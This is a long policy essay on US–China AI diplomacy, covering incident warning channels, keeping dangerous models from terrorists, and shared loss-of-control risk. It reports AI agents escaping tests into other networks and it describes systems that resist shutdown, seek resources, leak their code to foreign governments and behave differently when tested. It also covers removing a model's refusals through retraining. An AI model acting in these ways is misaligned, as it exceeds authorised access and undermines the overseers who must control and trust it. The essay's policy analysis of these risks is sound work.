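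The United States and Russia extended their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow continued to deny interfering, and the link offered no way to establish who was telling the truth.

### What should count as an incident?

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical failure could then look like an attack, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). LaRoche's example of Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow supports the point. Their 1971 agreement relied on a fairly clear idea of what a nuclear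 weapons accident would be, while "AI incident" could mean anything from a chatbot's bad advice to a blackout.

One possible trigger for a warning, adapted from the 1986 convention, is an AI system acting outside its operator's authority in a way that has affected, or may affect, an important system in the other country. The incidents of 2026 show which events it would cover.

The best-known incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Xiao writes that an OpenAI agent reportedly got out of a test and into a Hugging Face environment, and that the defenders contained it with help from an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Biddle, OpenAI has disclosed that its software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal testing. The evidence for the Chinese model's role is weaker, since Xiao mentions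 it second-hand and in passing.

The case is weak evidence for Xiao's view that international cooperation matters when AI fails, because the model was open-weight and the defenders could have used it without contacting China. The case does show that a defender may benefit from a rival country's technology. But both companies were American, so the proposed trigger wouldn't have required a warning to Beijing.

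A less famous case comes closer. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, an American AI system would have entered a Chinese government network with no order from Washington. The two governments would need to settle questions beforehand, such as whether a statistics service is "important" enough to trigger a warning.

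A warning can also come too late. Al-Sayed writes that some of the year's breaches came to light only months later, and some only because companies reported themselves. The US government only encourages companies to share their models with it. A government can't send the first warning about an incident it doesn't know about, but it can still answer a rival's question about one it has just heard of. Al-Sayed therefore goes too far in concluding that a channel is pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable.

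Washington may resist such rules. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. A domestic law requiring American companies to report serious incidents to the US government would avoid that objection, though it would still be regulation.

### The first hour of an invented incident

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that manages computer networks. The agent goes beyond its task and disrupts the control systems of an American electricity company. Two million people lose power, as does an air base that belongs to the US nuclear forces. American engineers trace the activity to servers that the Chinese company rents in a third country. They can't tell whether the company lost control of its agent, whether criminals stole it, or whether the Chinese military is using the company as cover.

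The air base makes the incident much more dangerous. Al-Sayed warns about cyberattacks on networks that conventional and nuclear forces share, and notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some severe non-nuclear attacks. American officials would have to decide quickly whether a war was starting.

| Time | What the two sides know | What they need to say |
|---|---|---|
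| 0–10 minutes | The United States sees the failures and a link to a Chinese company. China may know nothing. | The United States describes the disruption, asks whether China ordered it and asks for help stopping it. |
| 10–20 minutes | Chinese officials start calling the company and their own military. | China confirms that it has the message and says when it will reply. |
| 20–40 minutes | The company finds that its agent is responsible. | China says that it gave no order, that the company is cutting off the agent, and which accounts and servers the Americans should block. |
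| 40–60 minutes | The disruption is slowing, but the cause is still unclear. | The United States says whether the activity has stopped. Each side says what it is still checking and sets a time for the next message. |

During this hour, nobody needs to explain how the agent went wrong. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, suggests that a government could describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, Baptista and Chen report. The third option is valuable because it lets officials reply before they know what happened. If China called the operation accidental after 15 minutes and then discovered that one of its own military units was involved, the Americans would have good reason to doubt everything else it said.

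Jiang also worries about defences that respond automatically. If an American system struck back at the rented servers, China might mistake the response for an attack before its officials had found the agent, so the American side would also need to tell China what its own systems were doing.

### Secrets, silence and lies

Even a short warning can reveal sensitive information. If American officials list every control system that failed, they show China which systems are easy to break. If they explain how they traced the agent, they reveal what American intelligence can see. China might have to disclose that an unreleased model was far more capable than anyone thought. The software flaw the agent used would be the hardest detail to share. Telling the Americans about it would help them repair their systems, but Chinese intelligence might have been saving it for its own use.

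Most of the secret details can wait. With a list of accounts and servers to block, the other side can stop the agent without learning about the model inside it. The exception is a flaw that other copies of the agent are still exploiting, because the other side has to know what the flaw is to fix it.

A government might stay silent because it doesn't know what has happened, or because its leaders haven't agreed on what to say. It might also fear the consequences of admitting fault. Xiao recalls that Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies in 2026, in the dispute over whether they had copied American models. Chinese officials who reported a runaway agent might reasonably expect Washington to use the report as grounds for more sanctions. The two governments could promise not to use warnings this way, but that wouldn't bind the US Congress.

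Governments have also passed off deliberate acts as accidents. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the United States said that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. The Soviets then revealed that they had captured the pilot. In 2023 China said that the balloon crossing the United States was a civilian craft, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course, but American officials called it a surveillance balloon. Rivals would be just as suspicious of a claim that an AI agent had escaped from a test.

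A hypothetical example shows how the content of a warning can make it more believable. Suppose there are 100 accidents and 100 deliberate attacks that look the same from outside. Governments behind the accidents say "this was an accident" in 90 cases, and attackers falsely claim the same in 60. Of the 150 claims, 90 are true, so the claim raises the chance that an incident was an accident only from 50 to 60 percent.

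Suppose that the warning must also include information that lets the victim stop the agent. Governments behind the accidents still send it in 90 cases, but attackers do so in only 10, because it would end their own attack. The warning is now 90 percent likely to be honest. Real officials wouldn't have such exact figures, and an attacker that had already done enough damage might send the information anyway. Even so, help with stopping the agent is better evidence of an accident than an apology is.

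Silence is dangerous because the victim may mistake an accident for an attack. In the first version, silence follows 10 accidents and 40 attacks, so a victim that hears nothing would see a four-in-five chance that it was attacked. But the other government might be silent only because the company hadn't told it anything. Setting up a channel makes this worse, since the victim now expects to hear something.

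### False comfort

The main objection to the channel is that leaders may rely on it and then find it doesn't work. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing US–China military hotline because Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the balloon incident. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response. That "may take days if not longer", according to Baptista and Chen, but the invented incident allows only an hour.

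A warning can also fail after it arrives if it isn't passed on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket, having notified Russia weeks earlier as it was asked to. The notice never reached the crews of Russia's warning radars, who thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike.

An attacker could also misuse the channel by claiming that its attack was an accident and asking the victim to wait while the attack continued. The victim can limit this risk by agreeing to wait only until a fixed time, and only if the damage is slowing. It should keep its defences on whatever the message says.

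These objections are good reasons not to depend on the channel, but they don't show that the two countries would be safer without one. Freeman's is the most serious, because it concerns how the Chinese government makes decisions, which better equipment won't change. Beijing could reduce the delay by approving in advance a reply confirming that the message has arrived and officials are investigating, which a duty officer could send without asking anyone. Regular test messages, which operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged every hour, would also show whether an unanswered warning meant a broken line or a refusal.

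China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a proposal for "selective sharing" from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The two sides would start with the easier step of exchanging limited information about incidents that worry them, including incidents already in the news, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. EconoTimes reports that Chan also favours limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, but warns that distrust could get in the way.

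This approach could produce the shared criteria that LaRoche finds missing. American and Chinese officials could take the Australian case, pretend that the service was Chinese, and have each side write down whether it would have sent a warning, when and to whom. Neither side would reveal secrets, and they could negotiate wherever their answers differed. The exercise wouldn't show whether anyone in Beijing is allowed to answer at three in the morning. Testing that would require the two governments to agree to an unannounced drill.

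## Can rivals keep dangerous AI from terrorists and third states?

The United States and China could slow the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and other states, but only if both tried. If companies in one country publish their best models for anyone to download, restrictions in the other delay the spread by little more than the months it takes for the published models to match the restricted ones.

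Neither power expects to disarm the other, but both could be harmed if many others gained the means to make a pathogen or cripple a power grid. The danger grows with the number of people who have those means. If each holder had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the yearly risk would be about 2 percent with two holders and 63 percent with a hundred. Deterrence makes the difference larger, because Washington and Beijing each know that the other would retaliate, while a terrorist group has no cities to retaliate against.

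A lack of skill has protected the public from some terrorist groups. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had money, laboratories and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993. Nobody fell ill, because the sect had used a strain meant for vaccines. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas. An AI model with expert knowledge of microbiology might have caught the anthrax mistake.

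### Bessent's proposal and the Mythos scare

During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The immediate worry was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. It had exposed serious flaws in software that banks and other companies relied on, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt financial markets. The US Treasury was helping the country's 11 largest banks repair their systems, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026), which helps explain why a finance minister made the proposal. Chinese banks presumably run some of the same software, so Beijing also had reason to worry about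 who could use Mythos.

According to Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent added that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" and that he doubted they would be happening if China were as far ahead. That is an odd basis for cooperation, because a terrorist with a stolen model threatens both countries, whichever leads, and an American lead of three to nine months could disappear. Lawder also quotes him promising to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then take them to the world, which gives Beijing a reason to see the protocol as an American project.

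Semafor reported that Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details. Few details have followed, and by November neither government had announced the protocol.

### How the superpowers kept the bomb from spreading

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because Washington and Moscow cooperated.

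The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, but they promised not to pass the weapons on. Every other member agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections of its nuclear industry. In return, these members received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Talks between the superpowers had stalled for years over an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to control of nuclear weapons. Washington dropped the plan, and in August 1967 the two sides submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The United States therefore gave up something in its competition with the Soviet Union to secure non-proliferation.

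In the summer of 1977, Soviet satellite pictures showed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow and Washington had recently backed opposite sides in Angola's civil war, but the Soviet government told the Carter administration about the site, and American satellites confirmed it. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany then pressed South Africa, and on 23 August Carter announced that it had promised not to test. The pressure prevented a test, but South Africa went on enriching uranium and built six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990 as apartheid was ending.

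The Americans didn't need to trust the Soviet warning, because they could photograph the desert themselves. The United States would find it much harder to confirm a Chinese warning that a third country was training a model to design pathogens.

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries, including both superpowers, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. The group later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union often favoured stricter rules than France and West Germany, American allies whose companies wanted to sell nuclear plants.

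Rivalry with the Soviet Union still weakened American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, then restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. Pakistan developed nuclear weapons, and A. Q. Khan, who had led its uranium enrichment, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private suppliers.

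After Khan's network came to light, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard dangerous materials and to control exports. It sets no penalties, and many governments have been slow to pass or enforce the laws. But it shows that the major powers can agree on rules against terrorists even when they disagree about which states should have a weapon.

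The nuclear effort also had an advantage over AI control because building a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and is used up with the bomb. A frontier model is similarly hard to train, but it is easy to copy.

### The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang set out a strategy for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They propose deterring rivals from a bid for dominance, staying competitive, and keeping dangerous AI from what they call rogue actors, chiefly terrorists. As a precedent, they point out that great powers limited terrorists' access to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons while remaining rivals.

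Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's non-proliferation proposals cover chips, model weights and the use of models. Governments would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like fissile material, tracking where each one is and who owns it. Sellers would need licences and would vet their buyers, and chips could carry features that confirm their location or disable them in unauthorised places. Developers would protect weights from hackers and from their own employees. They would also train models to refuse dangerous requests and limit the riskiest capabilities, such as expert virology, to users they had vetted.

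The comparison with bomb fuel fits a group that wants to train its own frontier model, because training would take thousands of chips, but it fits poorly once a group has the weights, because running them takes only a few rented servers. Much of the plan therefore depends on developers keeping the weights of their most dangerous models private.

### Five tools

| Tool | What it could stop | Use against a downloaded model | Could it also hold back the rival? |
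|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Theft by hackers or insiders | None | Yes, by keeping out its spies |
| Checking customers | Dangerous people using a hosted model | Little, unless cloud companies check too | Yes, if companies refuse all its citizens |
| Tracking chips | Secret training and large-scale use | Some | Yes, more than any other tool here |
| Screening DNA orders | Making a pathogen from ordered DNA | As much as against a hosted one | Hardly |
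| Testing before release | Release of a model with dangerous skills | None after release | Somewhat, if one side controls the tests |

Weights are hard to protect because they are just files. Kimi K3, released by Moonshot in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fit on a portable hard drive.

Customer checks work like those at a bank. The company confirms who is asking for access, looks for suspicious use and can close the account. The checks fail when someone with a legitimate account resells access, which already happens.

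A trusted server can check a chip's approximate location by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can be no more than about 150 kilometres from the server. This shows that the chip hasn't left the area, but not what the chip is doing.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and ask who the customer is. This check applies whichever AI model the customer used, because it happens when they order the DNA. But not every company screens, a careful buyer could split an order between several companies, and AI can redesign a toxin so that its DNA no longer resembles the original. Cyberattacks have no equivalent checkpoint because the attacker doesn't have to order anything.

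Testing before release is useful only if somebody can act on the results. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot had put it online but before the date set for publishing its weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards didn't block requests for help with attacks or exploits (working methods of breaking in through a software flaw). There was still time to strengthen the safeguards, but neither the British nor the American government could force Moonshot, a Chinese company, to do it. They also wouldn't tell Moonshot everything they know about weapons, because the tests themselves can reveal secrets.

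### Why China gives models away

A company that hosts its own model can block a user or repair a safeguard overnight. Once the weights are public, it can't do either for copies people have downloaded, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) explains. Anyone with some skill can also train a copy to stop refusing requests.

China has good competitive reasons to accept this. Foreign companies can build products on Chinese models without depending on servers in China, and outside developers improve the models for free. Publishing the weights also eases the chip shortage, because others can run the models on their own machines. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

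American chip controls may have strengthened these incentives. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy moves, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the chip controls. This doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift, and China was already promoting open-source software before them. But if the controls did contribute, a policy meant to keep strong AI from China has made it harder to keep it from others, including terrorists and third states.

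Beijing is now drafting its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed banning exports of 14 technologies, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). AsiaOne reports that the draft would also restrict AI tools that look for software flaws. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, gives further details from a social media account linked to Chinese state television. According to that account, the draft sets thresholds for large models of 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology, but the rules would not cover access through an app or a paid connection. The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already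 registered and won the right to publish models openly and license them abroad.

That was less than a week after the draft appeared, so the rules needn't stop open releases. But they would give the Chinese government a chance to block one, which the British and American testers lacked in July. The exemption for hosted models also makes sense for safety, because a company can still cut off a dangerous customer.

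### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Before the open release, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and dropped security exercises from reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, but it kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot wanted the model to know less about cyberattacks, because training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place for someone to unlock.

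The company then tested how well the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two other models' scores for comparison.

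| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 points over its predecessor. The removal cut that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Maier notes that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack and that it acquired the ability through broad training in code.

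An outsider could also restore some of the missing knowledge by retraining the model. Jin and colleagues found that versions that outside developers retrained repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard tests, although the advantage shrank as models got larger. Nobody has published a comparable test of retraining K3.1 Pro on hacking.

The method may work better for biology, because a model can write excellent code without any knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered material about biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models lost little general ability, and long attempts to retrain them did not supply the missing knowledge. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them.

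Moonshot says it doesn't want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. It argues that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. The second argument has some force, since a Chinese open model reportedly helped defend Hugging Face. But Moonshot's standard allows an open model to be as dangerous as the best closed models were a few months earlier, and that limit rises whenever an American laboratory advances the frontier. A downloaded copy also lacks the customer checks that come with closed models.

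### What attackers are using

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers combined automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to hosted models, so closing off open models wouldn't have stopped all the attackers. K3.1 Pro can't have started the rise, because Moonshot didn't publish the model's weights until November.

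The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers were faster and more persistent than before, but their methods were noisy enough to detect easily. This supports spending on defence as well as denial, and using a few months' delay to repair systems. That time may be short, since the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

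Pathogens are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because a bank can patch its software in days but no government can vaccinate a population that quickly. Keeping dangerous biological skills out of open models therefore matters more than keeping out hacking skills, and it also seems easier.

### A cartel of the strong?

Other countries could fairly object that two powers racing to build the strongest AI should not tell everyone else to do without it. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1990s its leaders called the system "nuclear apartheid". China, which would now be defending a similar arrangement, once denounced the treaty as a superpower plot and didn't join until 1992.

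Supporters of the nuclear treaty reply that many weaker states wanted it. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, promoted the idea at the United Nations years before the superpowers agreed on a text. A country that gave up the option of building a bomb also gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build one. Similarly, terrorists with a capable AI model would threaten poor countries too, and a poor country with few hospitals has more to fear from an engineered disease than the United States or China does.

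The reply is convincing about terrorists but weaker about states. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses only a weapon, while one that gives up frontier models could also lose better medicine, schools and industry. Washington and Beijing could offer hosted models instead, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology, but whoever hosts a model can switch it off during a quarrel. Brazil or Indonesia can guard against that by downloading a Chinese model.

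Third states will also ask what the two powers would give up. The nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, though many members of the treaty think they broke that promise. The mixed strategy includes no comparable promise. Third states would be more receptive if Washington and Beijing limited particular AI skills, such as designing pathogens, and applied the same limits to models sold at home.

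### Tools that also work against the rival

Most of these tools would be useful in the AI race even without a terrorist threat. Better security for American model weights keeps out Chinese intelligence as well as criminals. A system for tracking Nvidia's chips would help the United States enforce its export controls on China, and Beijing could suspect that a feature for switching off smuggled chips would one day be used on legal ones. China's draft rules also serve both purposes. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describe the changes as a way to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies, which includes keeping them from Americans.

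A government can therefore oppose a non-proliferation measure and still worry just as much about terrorists. Moonshot, the company that published its before-and-after hacking scores, shows how the two aims conflict. Constantin reports that the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, so an American official who wanted to discuss its methods would be dealing with a company suspected of breaking sanctions.

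One way to separate the aims is to ask whether both countries could adopt the same measure without either falling behind. Chip tracking fails this test as long as most of the best chips are American. DNA screening passes because each government can require it of its own companies without learning anything about the other's models. A shared rule against publishing weights that would help someone make a pathogen should pass too. It would do little to slow China in the race, since companies download the Chinese model Kimi for its coding.

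## Does the danger of losing control of AI give rivals a common interest?

An AI system that nobody could control would threaten both the United States and China, whichever of them built it, so each has a reason to want the other's AI to be controllable. But a government that trusts its own engineers to control advanced AI may see the same danger as a reason to build it first.

Terrorists are a convenient shared enemy because neither government is building them. An uncontrolled AI system would probably begin as one government's prize project.

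Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. The shared-danger argument has three steps:

1. A system outside anyone's control would harm both countries, including the one that built it.
2. Neither country can protect itself alone. An American president can make American laboratories more careful but can't switch off a system in a Chinese data centre, and Xi has the same problem in reverse.
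3. Each should therefore want the other's AI to be controllable, and should be willing to give something up for it.

The system could do harm without being hostile. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and being shut down would stop the system from pursuing its goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal could gather resources and resist its operators. Rivalry between countries might even help it escape. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising them world domination.

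The argument for a common interest works only if both governments believe in the danger at about the same time. The damage must also be able to spread across borders, even into a well-defended country. Each government must also doubt its own ability to build the system safely. A government without that doubt can accept that uncontrolled AI would be a disaster for everyone and still conclude that winning the race is the safest course.

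### When the leader trusts its own engineers

An example with invented numbers shows how much self-confidence matters. Suppose the leading country values winning the race at 1, losing at 0, a catastrophe at −2 and a joint limit on AI development at 0.5. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning. If the rival wins, there is a 20 percent chance that its system escapes control, which is a catastrophe for both countries.

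If the leader puts the risk from its own system at 2 percent, racing is worth

0.8 × (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 2) + 0.2 × (0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 2) ≈ 0.67

The leader therefore prefers racing over accepting the limit. If it estimates its own risk at 20 percent, racing is worth only 0.24, which is less than the limit is worth. The two choices are equally good when the estimate is about 9 percent.

If the true risk is 20 percent but the leader thinks it is 2 percent, the leader races when it would be better off accepting the limit. Confidence in one's own safety can therefore keep rivals from acting on a common interest, even if everyone agrees on how bad a catastrophe would be.

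Fear of the rival's AI does little to solve this. If the confident leader comes to believe that the rival's system would escape control 60 percent of the time, racing is still worth 0.51, slightly more than the limit. But a ten-point increase in the leader's chance of winning is now worth 0.21, up from 0.13. Warnings about Chinese AI could therefore persuade Washington to race harder.

The result also depends on the payoffs. A value of −2 is mild for a catastrophe that might kill everyone. At −10, racing is worth only 0.22 even to the confident leader, so it should accept the limit. Winning may also be worth less than the example assumes. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the winner is unlikely to take all, because strong models are becoming interchangeable and the most popular one in the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. If winning is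 worth 0.7 and losing 0.3, racing is worth 0.48 to the confident leader, slightly less than the limit.

Some people who build these systems are much less confident than the leader in the example. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The estimate covers AI from every developer over ten years, so it doesn't directly measure the risk from one country's system.

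Others give lower estimates of the danger. If any of several developers can go ahead alone, the one with the lowest estimate may determine the outcome, even when all of them are trying to be responsible. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". They also point out that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so good test results don't justify much confidence.

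### What Beijing has said

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi called for keeping AI "under human control". The Chinese account reproduced by Xiong covers this in one sentence, between mentions of online fraud and Taiwan. Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence", a list that makes AI sound more like an export than a danger.

Three days earlier *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had published a much stronger warning. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay added that no single country could manage such risks, which is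 the second step of the shared-danger argument.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. It adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

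The warning seems to have been deliberate, since Qiushi's website published it again in a shorter article on 27 November. But senior Chinese sources began giving this warning only recently. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI, including threats to the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Deepfakes and foreign influence campaigns that could upset social stability came first, and he didn't mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

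"Human control" may also mean something more specific in Beijing than in Washington. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's AI race as inseparable from preserving the Party's control. A party with that priority has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls, but it may be just as worried about one that obeys its critics.

### Why Washington trusts in its lead

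Trump has changed his mind repeatedly about cooperating on guardrails. In May 2026 he said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together" on them, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In September he resisted new guardrails and told the United Nations that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). On 20 November he said he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", according to the post by jacquesthibs, but the Chinese account doesn't mention any.

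American officials have been more consistent about staying ahead. Fudan University reports that Bessent called keeping the lead over China "of utmost importance." Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a September 2026 New York Times headline, according to which Trump said that reining in AI takes only a smart president. That view is close to that of the 2 percent leader in the example.

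Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead in AI offers protection. A country nine months ahead could spend four of those months making its system safer and still finish first, while a country level with its rival would lose the race if it paused to do the same. The leader could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and would then accept American terms. The plan also assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety, and they doubt that an administration that has shown little concern for alignment would do so. The last objection seems to me the most damaging, because a lead of three to nine months gives no protection if the leader uses all of it to get further ahead.

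Beliefs about China also help keep the United States racing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes often hearing the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. People in the AI industry have often used this argument to defend American strategy to him right after admitting that they weren't experts on China. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence yet, but they warn that the American belief could make it start.

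### Real fear or useful argument?

A warning about AI can be sincere and also serve a government's other aims. The *Qiushi* essay says repeated unilateral export controls by "certain countries", evidently the United States above all, have damaged the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. It recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic given the level of trust between the two sides, but none of these projects would help stop a runaway AI system.

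An article on the website China-US Focus more openly treats the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model as a diplomatic opportunity for China to break the West's technological monopolies and promote reforms in global governance. Americans can also use the danger to their advantage. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but argues that they shouldn't be a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

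A Chinese call for a joint limit would be weak evidence that China fears losing control of AI. In the example, the trailing country wins only 20 percent of the time, so racing is worth at most 0.2 to it. It should prefer a limit worth 0.5 even if it thinks the danger is imaginary.

But China has rejected American calls to slow down, which it sees as an attempt to hold it back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). This makes sense if a limit would freeze the American lead, because the limit would then be worth much less than 0.5 to China. The rejection could also mean that Chinese leaders expect to win more often than the example assumes, or that they don't take the danger very seriously.

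A government would give better evidence that it believes in the danger if it weakened its position in the race, for example by delaying one of its best models until stronger controls were in place. Each side would rather the other went first. Fudan University calls access to chips the most readily verifiable test of sincerity in the AI talks, but that test would require the United States to give up far more than China would.

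### What a red line would forbid

Catastrophic thresholds, or red lines, would turn the common interest into rules. The best-known proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five things no AI system should do. The tests and costs in this table are illustrations and were not part of their statement.

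| Red line | A possible test | Cost in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval and help | In a sealed network, see whether the system can set up a working copy or train a better model | High, because laboratories want AI that does AI research |
| Unduly increasing its own power and influence | Give it a task and see whether it takes money or access it doesn't need | Low |
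| Substantially helping someone design weapons of mass destruction | Compare how far people get with and without it | Low |
| Carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own | Let it attack a replica of a real network | High, because the same skills help defenders and spies |
| Misleading its developers or regulators about the other four | Compare its behaviour when it does and doesn't appear to know it is being tested | Low, since developers don't want this |

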